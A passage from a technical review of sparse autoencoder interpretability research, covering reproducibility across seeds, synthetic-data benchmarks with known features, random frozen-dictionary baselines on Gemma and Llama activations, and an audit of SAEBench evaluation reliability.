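Peng and colleagues compared their SAEs with PCA and k-means clustering, but they did not test a random-weight version of either of their two trained networks. Persistence could therefore still come from the text. For example, an untrained embedding model that averages random token vectors would represent a text as a sum of word directions, weighted by how often each word appears. This sum would be sparse for short texts. The atoms would be common words, which SAEs of every size could find. SAEs trained on different English datasets could find them too, because Wikipedia and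 the rest of the web share most of their common words.

The largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs shared about 11,000 latents that fired on much the same texts. Two networks might share these because training leads both to the same concepts, or because both received the same texts.

In the only direct comparison of trained and random networks, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on a randomly initialized GPT-2. The share of stable latents was much smaller than in the trained network, and most latents were unstable over a wide range of matching thresholds, although auto-interpretability scores could still be high. Reproducibility therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which auto-interpretability scores might not have done.

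This is hard to explain with the simplest version of the preservation account, in which fixed token vectors should be easy to find again. The reason may be that the SAEs had only 16,384 latents for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and had to use 64 at a time, far more than a single token needs. SAEs trained with different seeds might then group different tokens into the same latent and choose the remaining active latents arbitrarily. Testing a random-weight network with larger dictionaries and fewer active latents would show whether this explanation is right. Repeating the test across dictionary sizes would show whether the persistence that Peng and colleagues found depends on training.

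### A reproducible core

The strong claim that a trained SAE gives the one right dictionary for a layer is false for the SAEs in common use. Retraining an SAE on the same network and data with a different seed replaces between about a quarter and 70% of the latents, depending on the set-up and the matching rule. The replaced latents can have good descriptions, so a readable latent in a single SAE may be one of several ways to divide the same region.

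There is good support for the weaker claim that common latents tend to reappear across seeds, sizes and datasets. In GPT-2, the stable ones account for most of the SAE's contribution to the network's predictions. Researchers can also identify the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most reproducible and trained them briefly. The resulting SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents.

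It is still unknown whether a complete and unique dictionary exists behind this core. The theorems show that one could exist, and that the disagreement between today's SAEs might come from imperfect training, a wrong limit on active latents or a dictionary that is too small. But they assume that activations are exact sparse sums of fixed directions, and persistent latents are only indirect evidence for that. Agreement between SAEs cannot settle the question, because SAEs can learn the same wrong directions with every seed, as the Cyrillic example shows. A direct check requires data whose true features the researcher already knows.

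## Tests on synthetic data with known features

To make synthetic data, a researcher draws a set of feature directions, chooses at random which features are active in each sample and how strongly, and adds up the active directions, scaled by their strengths. An SAE receives only the sums. The researcher can then compare the SAE's latents with the original features, which nobody can do for a language model.

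Synthetic data are built to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis, so if an SAE misses the features, the cause must be the SAE, its settings or the difficulty of the mixture. The data can be used to test whether high explained variance at low L0 shows that an SAE has found the right directions. They cannot be used to test whether training creates features or whether later layers use them, because no network produced the data. Auto-interpretability scores do not apply either, because the features have no meanings.

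The usual measure of recovery is each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent's decoder direction. A value of 1 means the SAE has found the feature's direction exactly.

### Early successes

In their work on superposition, Elhage and colleagues chose the features of their small networks themselves. They compared the networks' task to compressed sensing, the recovery of a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. They did not test SAEs, but Sharkey, Braun and Millidge soon did, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), an interim research report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They generated synthetic data with twice as many features as dimensions, using the method that Heap and colleagues later borrowed.

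An SAE with an L1 penalty recovered almost all of the features. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it might reconstruct the data well without finding the directions that generated it. The penalty's coefficient had to be in the right range, but that range spanned almost a factor of ten. Using a dictionary with up to eight times as many latents as there were features also did little harm.

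When the coefficient was too low, the SAE had a low reconstruction error but recovered the true features poorly. Conjecture therefore looked for signs of success that can be measured without knowing the true features, such as agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. It reasoned that dictionaries containing the true features would agree, whereas wrong ones could differ in many ways. Later studies that compare dictionaries across seeds and sizes rely on the same idea, which the Cyrillic example calls into question.

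Results from a small language model looked different enough from those on synthetic data that the researchers called for more experiments. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* reproduced the result on synthetic data and described the original method as struggling on real models.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues thought that tests with about twice as many features as dimensions were too easy, since SAEs for language models often have at least 32 times as many latents as dimensions. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and activated 20 features per sample on average, with strengths mostly near 1. To favor the SAEs, they gave each one 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, and made the features independent of one another.

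In the first version of the test, every feature was equally common. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on each sample, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. This is plausible, but the number of active features varied from sample to sample, typically between about 15 and 25, so BatchTopK's flexible budget should have suited the data better than a fixed 20. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, and Korznikov and colleagues regard it as an artifact of the simple setting.

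In the second version, the features had very different frequencies, as they probably do in real networks. The most common were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about 3 per million. All four SAEs had an explained variance of 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, almost exclusively the most common ones.

The share of features an SAE recovers can overstate how much it misses. With these frequencies, the most common 43% of features account for almost 99% of all the times a feature is active, so TopK may have missed little apart from very rare features. The most common 8% account for only about 55%, so the other three SAEs missed features responsible for nearly half of the activity, yet they still matched TopK's explained variance.

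A rough calculation shows how an SAE can reconstruct these data with the wrong directions. Suppose an encoder takes the dot product of a sample with each true direction. For an inactive feature, the result sums about 20 small overlaps and has a standard deviation of nearly half the strength of a typical active feature. Because there are almost 3,200 inactive features, around 50 of them would score at least as high as a typical active one, compared with only about ten of the 20 active features. The encoder would therefore often choose the wrong latents even with the correct dictionary, though the ones it chose would still point roughly towards the sample. Many other dictionaries can presumably reconstruct the data about as well.

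### Absorption

Features in real networks are unlikely to be independent, and dependence creates further problems. Researchers have isolated three of these problems in tiny data sets with perpendicular features and no superposition.

Absorption, described above for the animal and dog features, can happen when one feature never occurs without another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) illustrates it with the word "short", which always starts with S. Suppose the direction for "starts with S" is (1, 0) and the direction for "short" is (0, 1), so "short" has the activation (1, 1). The correct dictionary needs two latents for this word, with a total strength of 2. A different dictionary keeps (1, 0) but replaces (0, 1) with (0.71, 0.71), which can reproduce (1, 1) by itself with a strength of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every word perfectly, but the second is sparser.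 Its latent for "starts with S" fires on "snow" and "seven" but not on "short".

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues produced this effect in an SAE with four latents, trained on four features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latents for those two showed absorption, while the other two latents were still correct.

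Absorption also occurs in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. One latent detects words that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short"; a latent for that word fires instead. Someone who looked only at passages where the first latent fires would see nothing wrong. Every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed some absorption.

### Hedging

In *Feature Hedging* (2025), Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tested what happens when an SAE has too few latents. They trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two features. The latent learned the more common feature correctly when the features were independent, but often mixed the two when they were correlated.

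In one example, the first feature occurs alone in 30% of samples and together with the second in 10%, and the remaining samples are empty. Let the features' directions be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and all strengths be 1. A single latent that points along (1, 0) misses the second feature whenever it occurs, so the average squared error is 0.10. The best single direction is about (0.96, 0.29), which lowers the error to 0.07. The latent now partly represents both features because this improves reconstruction. If the second feature tends to occur without the first, the latent instead gains a negative component along the second feature's direction.

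Hedging gets worse in smaller dictionaries and absorption gets worse in larger ones, so no dictionary size avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries are more prone to hedging.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents now represented, they should lose those parts, which would shift their directions along the new latents' directions more than along random ones. The old latents shifted this way in dictionaries of every size from 128 to 65,536 latents, though much less in the larger ones.

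### The wrong L0

An SAE with enough latents can still learn the wrong directions if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, used five features in 20 dimensions. Each was active in 40% of samples, so the true L0, the average number of features active per sample, was 2. The first feature tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions exactly. Another SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct directions, but training moved it away from them. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature's direction.

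In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited SAEs to an L0 of 5. The trained SAE mixed features together and had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by reconstruction at equal sparsity, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's theoretical model, the correct dictionary is not even a local optimum when L0 is too low, so a better starting point would not help.

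An L0 of 18 also led to mixed latents, though many others stayed correct. An L0 that was too low affected every latent. Raising it to the right value later in training did not fully repair the damage, but lowering an L0 that started too high did.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, but the similarity between decoder directions can help estimate it. Mixing makes these directions more similar, and in the synthetic data their average similarity was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, similarity rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and latents were also best at detecting labelled concepts around that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. In one Gemma layer, similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the method is better at ruling out very low values than at finding the right one.

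None of these problems explains the failures on 3,200 equally common features, because those features were independent and the SAEs had the right size and target L0. Crowding is a more likely cause, along with the way each type of SAE enforces sparsity.

### A larger and more realistic benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines superposition, correlation and nesting in one synthetic dataset. The dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active per sample. The most common feature is active in about 40% of samples and the rarest in about 0.05%. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, like "golden retriever" under "dog" under "animal". A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together.

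The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents because dictionaries for language models probably have fewer latents than the models have features. To score SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for the feature it resembled most and calculated its F1 score. They also paired latents with features one to one and averaged the cosine similarity between the two directions in each pair.

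The tests covered five types of SAE, with L0 values from 15 to 45 and five seeds for each setting. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures of recovery, with an F1 score of about 0.88, even though their reconstruction was poor. Linear probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A linear readout can therefore separate these features well despite superposition, so superposition alone doesn't explain the SAEs' lower scores.

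Matching Pursuit SAEs, by contrast, reconstructed activations best but recovered the known features poorly. They select latents one at a time, whereas an ordinary encoder computes them all at once. Each step picks the latent that best fits what remains of the activation, then subtracts that latent's contribution.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As overlap increased, the Matching Pursuit SAE explained more variance but recovered the features less well, while the other SAEs explained less variance. Matching Pursuit's flexible encoder could apparently use the accidental overlaps to fit the data. Stronger correlations between features had a similar but milder effect on most types of SAE, raising explained variance and slightly lowering F1 scores.

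SAEs have since scored higher than 0.88. In early 2026, one of the benchmark's developers told Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, to improve SAEs on this benchmark and left it running overnight. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* reports that the F1 score reached 0.95 by morning and 0.97 within another day, matching the probes. One of Claude's changes, taken from a 2010 paper on sparse coding, lets the encoder correct its first estimate of the latents.

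The average cosine rose less, from 0.78 to 0.84. Even a decoder with 4,096 latents that received the true feature strengths reached only about 0.87. Latents can therefore fire at the right times and still have somewhat wrong directions, probably because a dictionary with too few latents mixes parts of other features into the ones it has. The developer suspects some of the gains are specific to this benchmark. Results on language models have been mixed, and the new encoder seemed to fail on them at the setting that had worked best on the synthetic data.

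### Which SAE recovers most?

Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four types of SAE on the same synthetic data and measured the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent. Random directions would give an average of roughly 0.15.

| Type of SAE | Average cosine, 20 active latents | Average cosine, 100 active latents | Explained variance, 20 active latents | Explained variance, 100 active latents |
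|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.947 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

Matryoshka SAEs come last here, although they came first in the benchmark's own results. The two comparisons used different training settings and measures of recovery, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include plain TopK. It is therefore still unclear which type of SAE is best at finding true features, even on synthetic data.

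Every type recovered more features with 100 active latents than with 20, although the true number is 34. This fits the finding that setting L0 too low does more harm than setting it too high.

Explained variance ranks the eight SAEs in this table in almost the same order as recovery does, but its value is a poor guide to how much an SAE has recovered. An explained variance of about 0.89 would look good for a language model, but two of the SAEs with that figure here have an average cosine of only 0.49 or 0.50, and another has 0.64. In the comparison that included Matching Pursuit, even the ranking was misleading.

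### How hard the tests are

SAEs did well on the 2022 data but badly on the 3,200 features, probably in part because the second problem is much harder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review that treats superposition as a sparse recovery problem, stresses that a stored feature is useful only to the extent that its value can be read back despite interference. Compressed sensing gives a rough estimate of when this is possible.

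Suppose someone already knows N random directions in n dimensions and wants to find which k of them are active. A common rule of thumb is that minimizing the total strength usually finds the right answer if n is larger than about 2k ln(N/n). This resembles the bound that Hillar and Sommer cite, with 2 in place of the unspecified constant. The last column below applies the rule to the three data sets. These figures are rough estimates and do not come from the studies.

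| Synthetic data | Features N | Dimensions n | Active k | 2k ln(N/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early test, 2022 | 512 | 256 | 5 | 7 |
| Equally common features | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 139 |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 208 |

The early test had far more dimensions than it needed, but the test with 3,200 features had too few, so even someone who knew the whole dictionary would often misidentify the active features with this method. SynthSAEBench has more than three times as many dimensions as the rule requires, so its SAEs' errors are harder to attribute to crowding.

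The rule assumes independent random directions, which SynthSAEBench only approximates, and it is accurate only when N is much larger than n. It also applies only to recovering the codes, not to learning the dictionary. TopK learned 99.9% of the 3,200 directions with fewer dimensions than the rule requires, so an SAE can learn almost all of the dictionary without meeting the requirement. Meeting it does not guarantee success either, because an SAE has to learn the dictionary as well as the codes, and its encoder is weaker than the algorithms the rule describes. Elhage and colleagues made a similar point about their toy networks.

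Real networks could have more or fewer dimensions than the rule requires. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions in its residual stream. The rule would require about 1,200 for a million features with 100 active at a time, and about 5,200 for a billion features with 200 active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the overlap between features in their benchmark to resemble what they would expect from a billion features in a model of this size, but nobody knows how many features such a model actually has.

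### What success and failure imply

These experiments show that an SAE can reconstruct well at a low L0 without having the right directions, so the common inference from good reconstruction to correct directions is unsound. The SAEs that recovered almost none of the 3,200 features explained about as much of the variance as the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, which explained at least 65%.

This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorems, which apply when reconstruction is exact or its error is close to the lowest possible. The true codes and directions for the 3,200 features would reproduce every sample exactly, so an SAE that leaves a third of the variance unexplained is far from the optimum. The SAE also recovered common features before rare ones, as one would expect from Peng and colleagues' theory.

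The experiments also don't show that SAEs for language models have failed to the same extent, because the data with 3,200 features may be more crowded than a real network's activations. Korznikov and colleagues argue that independent features make their test simpler than reality, so a more realistic test would only be harder. Correlated features would make it harder, but less crowding could make it easier.

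SAEs miss features even in synthetic data where the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction. So when SAEs trained on a real network miss concepts or disagree with one another, that is weak evidence that the network does not represent features as directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and say the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the hypothesis. This must be right for their own data, but it is only one possibility for language models, because an SAE could also fail if some concepts were not single directions. They point out that their benchmark reproduces several patterns from language models, such as the good recovery and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs. This makes their explanation more credible, but data with a different structure might produce the same patterns.

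One proposed test is to build synthetic datasets based on rival hypotheses about how language models represent features, then see which dataset makes SAEs behave most as they do on language models. One such hypothesis is that some features occupy curved surfaces instead of single directions.

Known features can also help researchers check the scores used to evaluate SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does this with SynthSAEBench, comparing a perfect SAE with deliberately damaged ones. No perfect SAE is available for real activations, but a damaged one is easy to make. Korznikov and colleagues did so by holding parts of the dictionary at random values.

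## Random dictionaries on real activations

An SAE with deliberately random parts can serve as a null model for the dictionary. The activations still come from a trained language model, and the researcher restricts only what the SAE can learn. If the restricted SAE scores as well as an ordinary one, a good score is not evidence that ordinary SAE training found the directions the network uses. The comparison therefore bears mainly on the uniqueness claim. Testing the training claim requires networks with random weights instead.

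### Three frozen baselines

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. For comparison, they trained three kinds of restricted SAE:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout, while the encoder learns when to use each one.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so each latent responds to a random projection of the activation, while the decoder learns which direction to add when the latent fires.
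- The soft-frozen decoder can move its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

The SAEs for Gemma had 73,728 latents, 32 times the 2,304 dimensions of the activation. Training one on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on a single GPU.

Korznikov and colleagues drew the random directions either uniformly or in a way that favored directions along which the activations vary more. Their main results use whichever method worked better for each baseline. The frozen encoder and the soft-frozen decoder did better with uniform directions, while the frozen decoder did better with directions that favored higher variance. With uniform directions, the frozen decoder's explained variance at layer 12 falls from 0.570 to 0.430, so part of its success comes from using information about how the activations vary.

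These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Top-1 probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Top-1 probing is the strictest form of sparse probing. It picks the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a labelled concept, then measures how well that latent alone classifies texts. Random guessing would score 0.5.

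The editing test uses RAVEL, a benchmark that checks whether changing some latents can alter one fact without altering others. Researchers take the statement "Paris is in France" and replace some of the latent values on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". Ideally, the network's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score is the average of how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

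To measure auto-interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues took 200 random latents from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 passages, then used the description to predict which of 100 other passages would activate it. Half of those passages activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

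Some of the restricted SAEs' latents look as abstract as those in published dictionaries. One in a soft-frozen SAE fires on words for kindness and other good traits in people, and one in a frozen-encoder SAE fires on the names of sports teams. Korznikov and colleagues chose these examples from the best-scoring latents in their samples, so the examples don't show what is typical.

### How well the baselines match

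According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But these scores come from different baselines. The probing score is from the frozen decoder, which is poor at editing, and the editing score is from the soft-frozen decoder, which is worse at probing. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure, and none matches its explained variance. The frozen decoder leaves 43% of the variance unexplained, almost three times as much as the trained SAE.

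In the later version of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues tested the differences for statistical significance. They made 30 comparisons for each measure, covering five baseline set-ups, two types of SAE and three layers. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for top-1 probing and in 20 for editing. One of the 30 comparisons is too easy for the trained SAE, because the frozen decoder it was compared with on Llama explained no variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing.

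On top-1 probing, the trained SAE had the higher average in all 30 comparisons. Scores varied so much between runs that nine of the differences could be due to chance, but this doesn't establish that the methods perform equally well. At layer 12, the standard deviation of the trained SAE's score was 0.026, about as large as its lead over the frozen decoder. The leads are clearer when the classifier can use five latents, with the trained SAE scoring 0.849, the frozen decoder 0.797 and the soft-frozen decoder 0.723.

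The editing scores should be measured from a different reference point. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails to alter the target but leaves every other fact intact. Relative to 0.5, the trained SAE at layer 12 gains 0.22, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder only 0.05. The soft-frozen decoder gains 0.23, so it does match the trained SAE.

At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, every score, including those of the trained SAEs, lies between about 0.48 and 0.53. The baselines score close to the trained SAEs there because hardly any of the SAEs can make the edits, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether trained directions are better than random ones.

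### What the frozen decoder still learns

Auto-interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The autoencoder with a frozen decoder still has a fully trained encoder, with about 170 million weights. Its good probing score therefore doesn't mean that random directions pick out concepts. An encoder can learn to detect concepts even if the directions its latents add to the reconstruction are random.

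The frozen encoder is the better null model for readability, because its latents fire according to random projections. The trained SAE's latents are clearly more readable than the frozen encoder's, which agrees with the low scores that Cunningham and colleagues found for random directions. Some of the random latents are still readable, probably because the trained network gives similar activations to similar text. If the activations for sports team names form a tight cluster, for example, a random direction may happen to have its highest values there.

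### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE in readability, editing and explained variance, so much of the argument rests on it. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its directions are effectively random. They consider an arbitrary feature direction and ask how likely it is to lie within a cosine of 0.8 of at least one of the m starting directions. In n dimensions, the probability is at most

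m · exp(−n × 0.8² / 2).

With m = 73,728 and n = 2,304, this is about 5 × 10⁻³¹⁶. They conclude that the dictionary can align with meaningful features only by chance, and must work by efficiently combining nearly fixed random directions.

The bound is correct, but it only rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much partial alignment the constraint allows. Let r be a latent's starting direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. The direction

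d = 0.8r + 0.6u

also has length one, and its cosine with r is exactly 0.8, so the constraint permits it. Its cosine with u is 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.021. Training can therefore point every latent towards a feature about 29 times as strongly as chance would.

Almost any given feature is nearly perpendicular to almost any random start, so training can set u freely. A latent that starts closer to the feature can end up slightly closer to it. The closest of 73,728 random directions should have a cosine of about 0.09 with a given feature, and moving it as far as the constraint allows raises this to about 0.67, just below the 0.7 that replication studies count as a match between two latents.

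Several latents can do better together. Suppose k latents with unrelated starting directions all lean towards u and fire with equal strength. Their components along u add up, while the random parts largely cancel. The cosine of their sum with u is

0.6k / √(0.36k² + 0.64k),

which is 0.73 for two latents, 0.86 for five and 0.92 for ten. With 160 latents active at a time, an SAE can afford such groups, though nobody has shown that soft-frozen SAEs use them. The soft-frozen decoder is therefore a constrained dictionary, not a random one, and its scores are poor evidence about what random directions can do.

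Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 because ordinary SAEs also seemed to stay near their starting points. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, against 0.86 at the end, while most directions had hardly moved. They call this lazy training. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) gives another example, an SAE with 2,048 latents on Pythia-160M whose final directions had a cosine similarity of 0.895 with their random starting values.

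If ordinary directions stay that close to their starting points, the constraint barely restricts the soft-frozen decoder, so the two should score alike. But then the ordinary SAE's directions are also largely random. A direction with a cosine of 0.895 to its start can have a cosine of at most 0.45 with anything perpendicular to that start, so it can't accurately copy an unrelated feature.

Some SAEs must move further from their random starting directions than soft-frozen ones can, since the seed studies found many latents whose directions had a cosine of 0.7 or more between runs. Two soft-frozen latents that started from unrelated directions and moved as far as they could towards the same feature would have a cosine of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Agreement across seeds should therefore distinguish a soft-frozen dictionary from a well-trained one, even where the usual scores do not.

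### Later tests of frozen dictionaries

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* accepts that an SAE can score highly on these measures even when training barely changes its directions, but cites a test in which a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries. The test uses indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" with the right name. Earlier research had identified the parts of GPT-2 Small that perform this task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) used this knowledge to evaluate SAEs, partly by measuring how well changing a few latents controls the network's behaviour on the task.

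Random directions should have trouble with such a test. Combining enough of them can produce any change to an activation, but making a small change to a specific property requires a few directions that already point the right way.

Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, compared six SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting values. One had a free decoder, two had soft-frozen decoders with limits of 0.8 and 0.9, and the other three differed in learning rate, sparsity or data order. Noël removed one latent at a time and recorded how much the network's next-token predictions changed.

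Researchers usually measure such an effect on the token where the latent fires most strongly, but that token depends on the SAE. Only 13.9% of latents fired most strongly on the same token in any two of the six SAEs. When Noël measured each SAE at its own tokens, 7.6% of the variance in the effects came from latents mattering more in one SAE than in another. Measuring the same 93 latents at shared tokens reduced this share to about zero. Holding the decoder near its initial values therefore made little difference to which of these latents mattered most.

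That supports the idea of lazy training, but only for short runs. Each SAE was trained on 12 million tokens, about a fortieth of what Korznikov and colleagues used, so even the free decoder may not have had time to move far. The 93 latents were also selected for firing on the same tokens in all six SAEs.

Noël also found that a comparison with a random dictionary can reverse when the effect is measured differently. Removing a latent from the rarest tenth of a trained dictionary typically had 0.68 times the effect of removing an equally rare latent from an untrained random one. Dividing each effect by the size of the change to the activation raised the ratio to 1.69. Both differences were statistically significant.

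### The best of 73,728

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the baselines' good probing scores to the number of latents. Among tens of thousands of random latents, some will line up with any given concept by chance, and top-1 probing uses only the best match.

Suppose the activations for two kinds of text differ by ten standard deviations along one direction and vary equally in all directions. A classifier that reads the activation along another direction, whose cosine with the first is c, is correct with probability Φ(5c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 54% for a typical random direction (c = 0.021) and 67% for the best of 73,728 (c = 0.09). Picking the best direction therefore produces a respectable score even though the dictionary doesn't contain the one that separates the texts almost perfectly.

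The best random direction keeps its advantage on new texts because it happens to point slightly towards the concept, and so carries some information about it. A good probing score from one latent in a large dictionary therefore doesn't show that the SAE has isolated the concept. Trained SAEs also benefit from selecting the best of many latents, so the difference between the scores of trained and frozen dictionaries is more informative than either score alone.

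The size of the dictionary does not explain the average auto-interpretability scores, although Korznikov and colleagues suggest that it does. They scored randomly chosen latents, not the best ones, so a larger dictionary shouldn't by itself raise the average. The soft-frozen decoder's average of 0.88 more likely comes from its trained encoder.

### An audit of the benchmarks

If trained and frozen dictionaries score similarly, the measure may be too noisy to tell them apart. David Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026) examines this possibility by auditing six evaluations from *SAEBench*.

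Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the evaluation's random seed. Any variation between runs is pure noise. If the five scores have a standard deviation s, two single scores must differ by about

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The factor 2.78 comes from the t-distribution for five runs.

| Evaluation | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
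|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

By this standard, one run of top-1 probing could not reliably detect the gap of 0.029 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder, though averaging over several runs helps. The gap of 0.052 for probing with five latents is well above the threshold. The threshold for causal editing is tiny, but it covers only the noise from repeating the evaluation. Across Korznikov and colleagues' runs, the trained SAE's editing score had a standard deviation of 0.049, so the soft-frozen decoder's lead of 0.008 is too small to show that it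 edits better.

The audit then tracked scores during training, because a good measure should usually improve as an SAE learns. Chanin trained four SAEs of different types on 1.5 billion tokens. When the tests removed 500 latents, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training progressed. When the tests removed the standard ten, the spurious correlation removal score still fell for two of the four SAEs.

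The other measures did not reliably detect small differences. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the versions with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the other scores, a different version came out best with each seed. A researcher who compares similar SAEs with one run each may therefore mistake the effect of the seed for a difference between the SAEs.

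*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also checks whether scores measure the right thing by comparing them with the truth on the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench*. When the task was to detect a single feature the SAE had room for, sparse probing scores with one latent had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones, across 35 trained SAEs and a few controls. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected such features with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine between its directions and the true ones was only 0.56 to 0.79. As with the frozen baselines on real activations, a high probing score is possible with inaccurate directions.

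Scores from targeted probe perturbation at its standard setting had about zero correlation with the SAEs' true quality. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, its scores had a correlation of −0.64 with true quality, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

Chanin recommends avoiding both tests. This also weakens the earlier comparison of Pythia-1B with its untrained version, where the two tests gave opposite results. Sparse probing is now the main test with labelled concepts that favours the trained network in that comparison.

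Two of the three measures in the main comparison of trained and frozen SAEs, auto-interpretability and RAVEL, require real language, so they have never been checked directly against known features. The most reliable measure in the audit was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes its classifiers more carefully. Running the frozen baselines on it would be an obvious next step.

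### Stricter tests of single latents

Average scores also hide differences between latents, and two studies have proposed stricter tests for individual latents. One focuses on auto-interpretability tests with random contrast passages, which seldom reveal that a latent fails to activate where it should.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test directly whether a latent misses text similar to the passages that activate it. They collect 15 activating passages, such as passages about watermelons, and ask a language model to write ten new ones like them. They show the model only the passages, not a written description of the latent, because a description might be wrong or too broad. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires.

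In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, 82 of 1,347 latents with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. So about 6% of these latents failed to activate on at least half of the passages that should have activated them. Absorption is one known cause of these failures.

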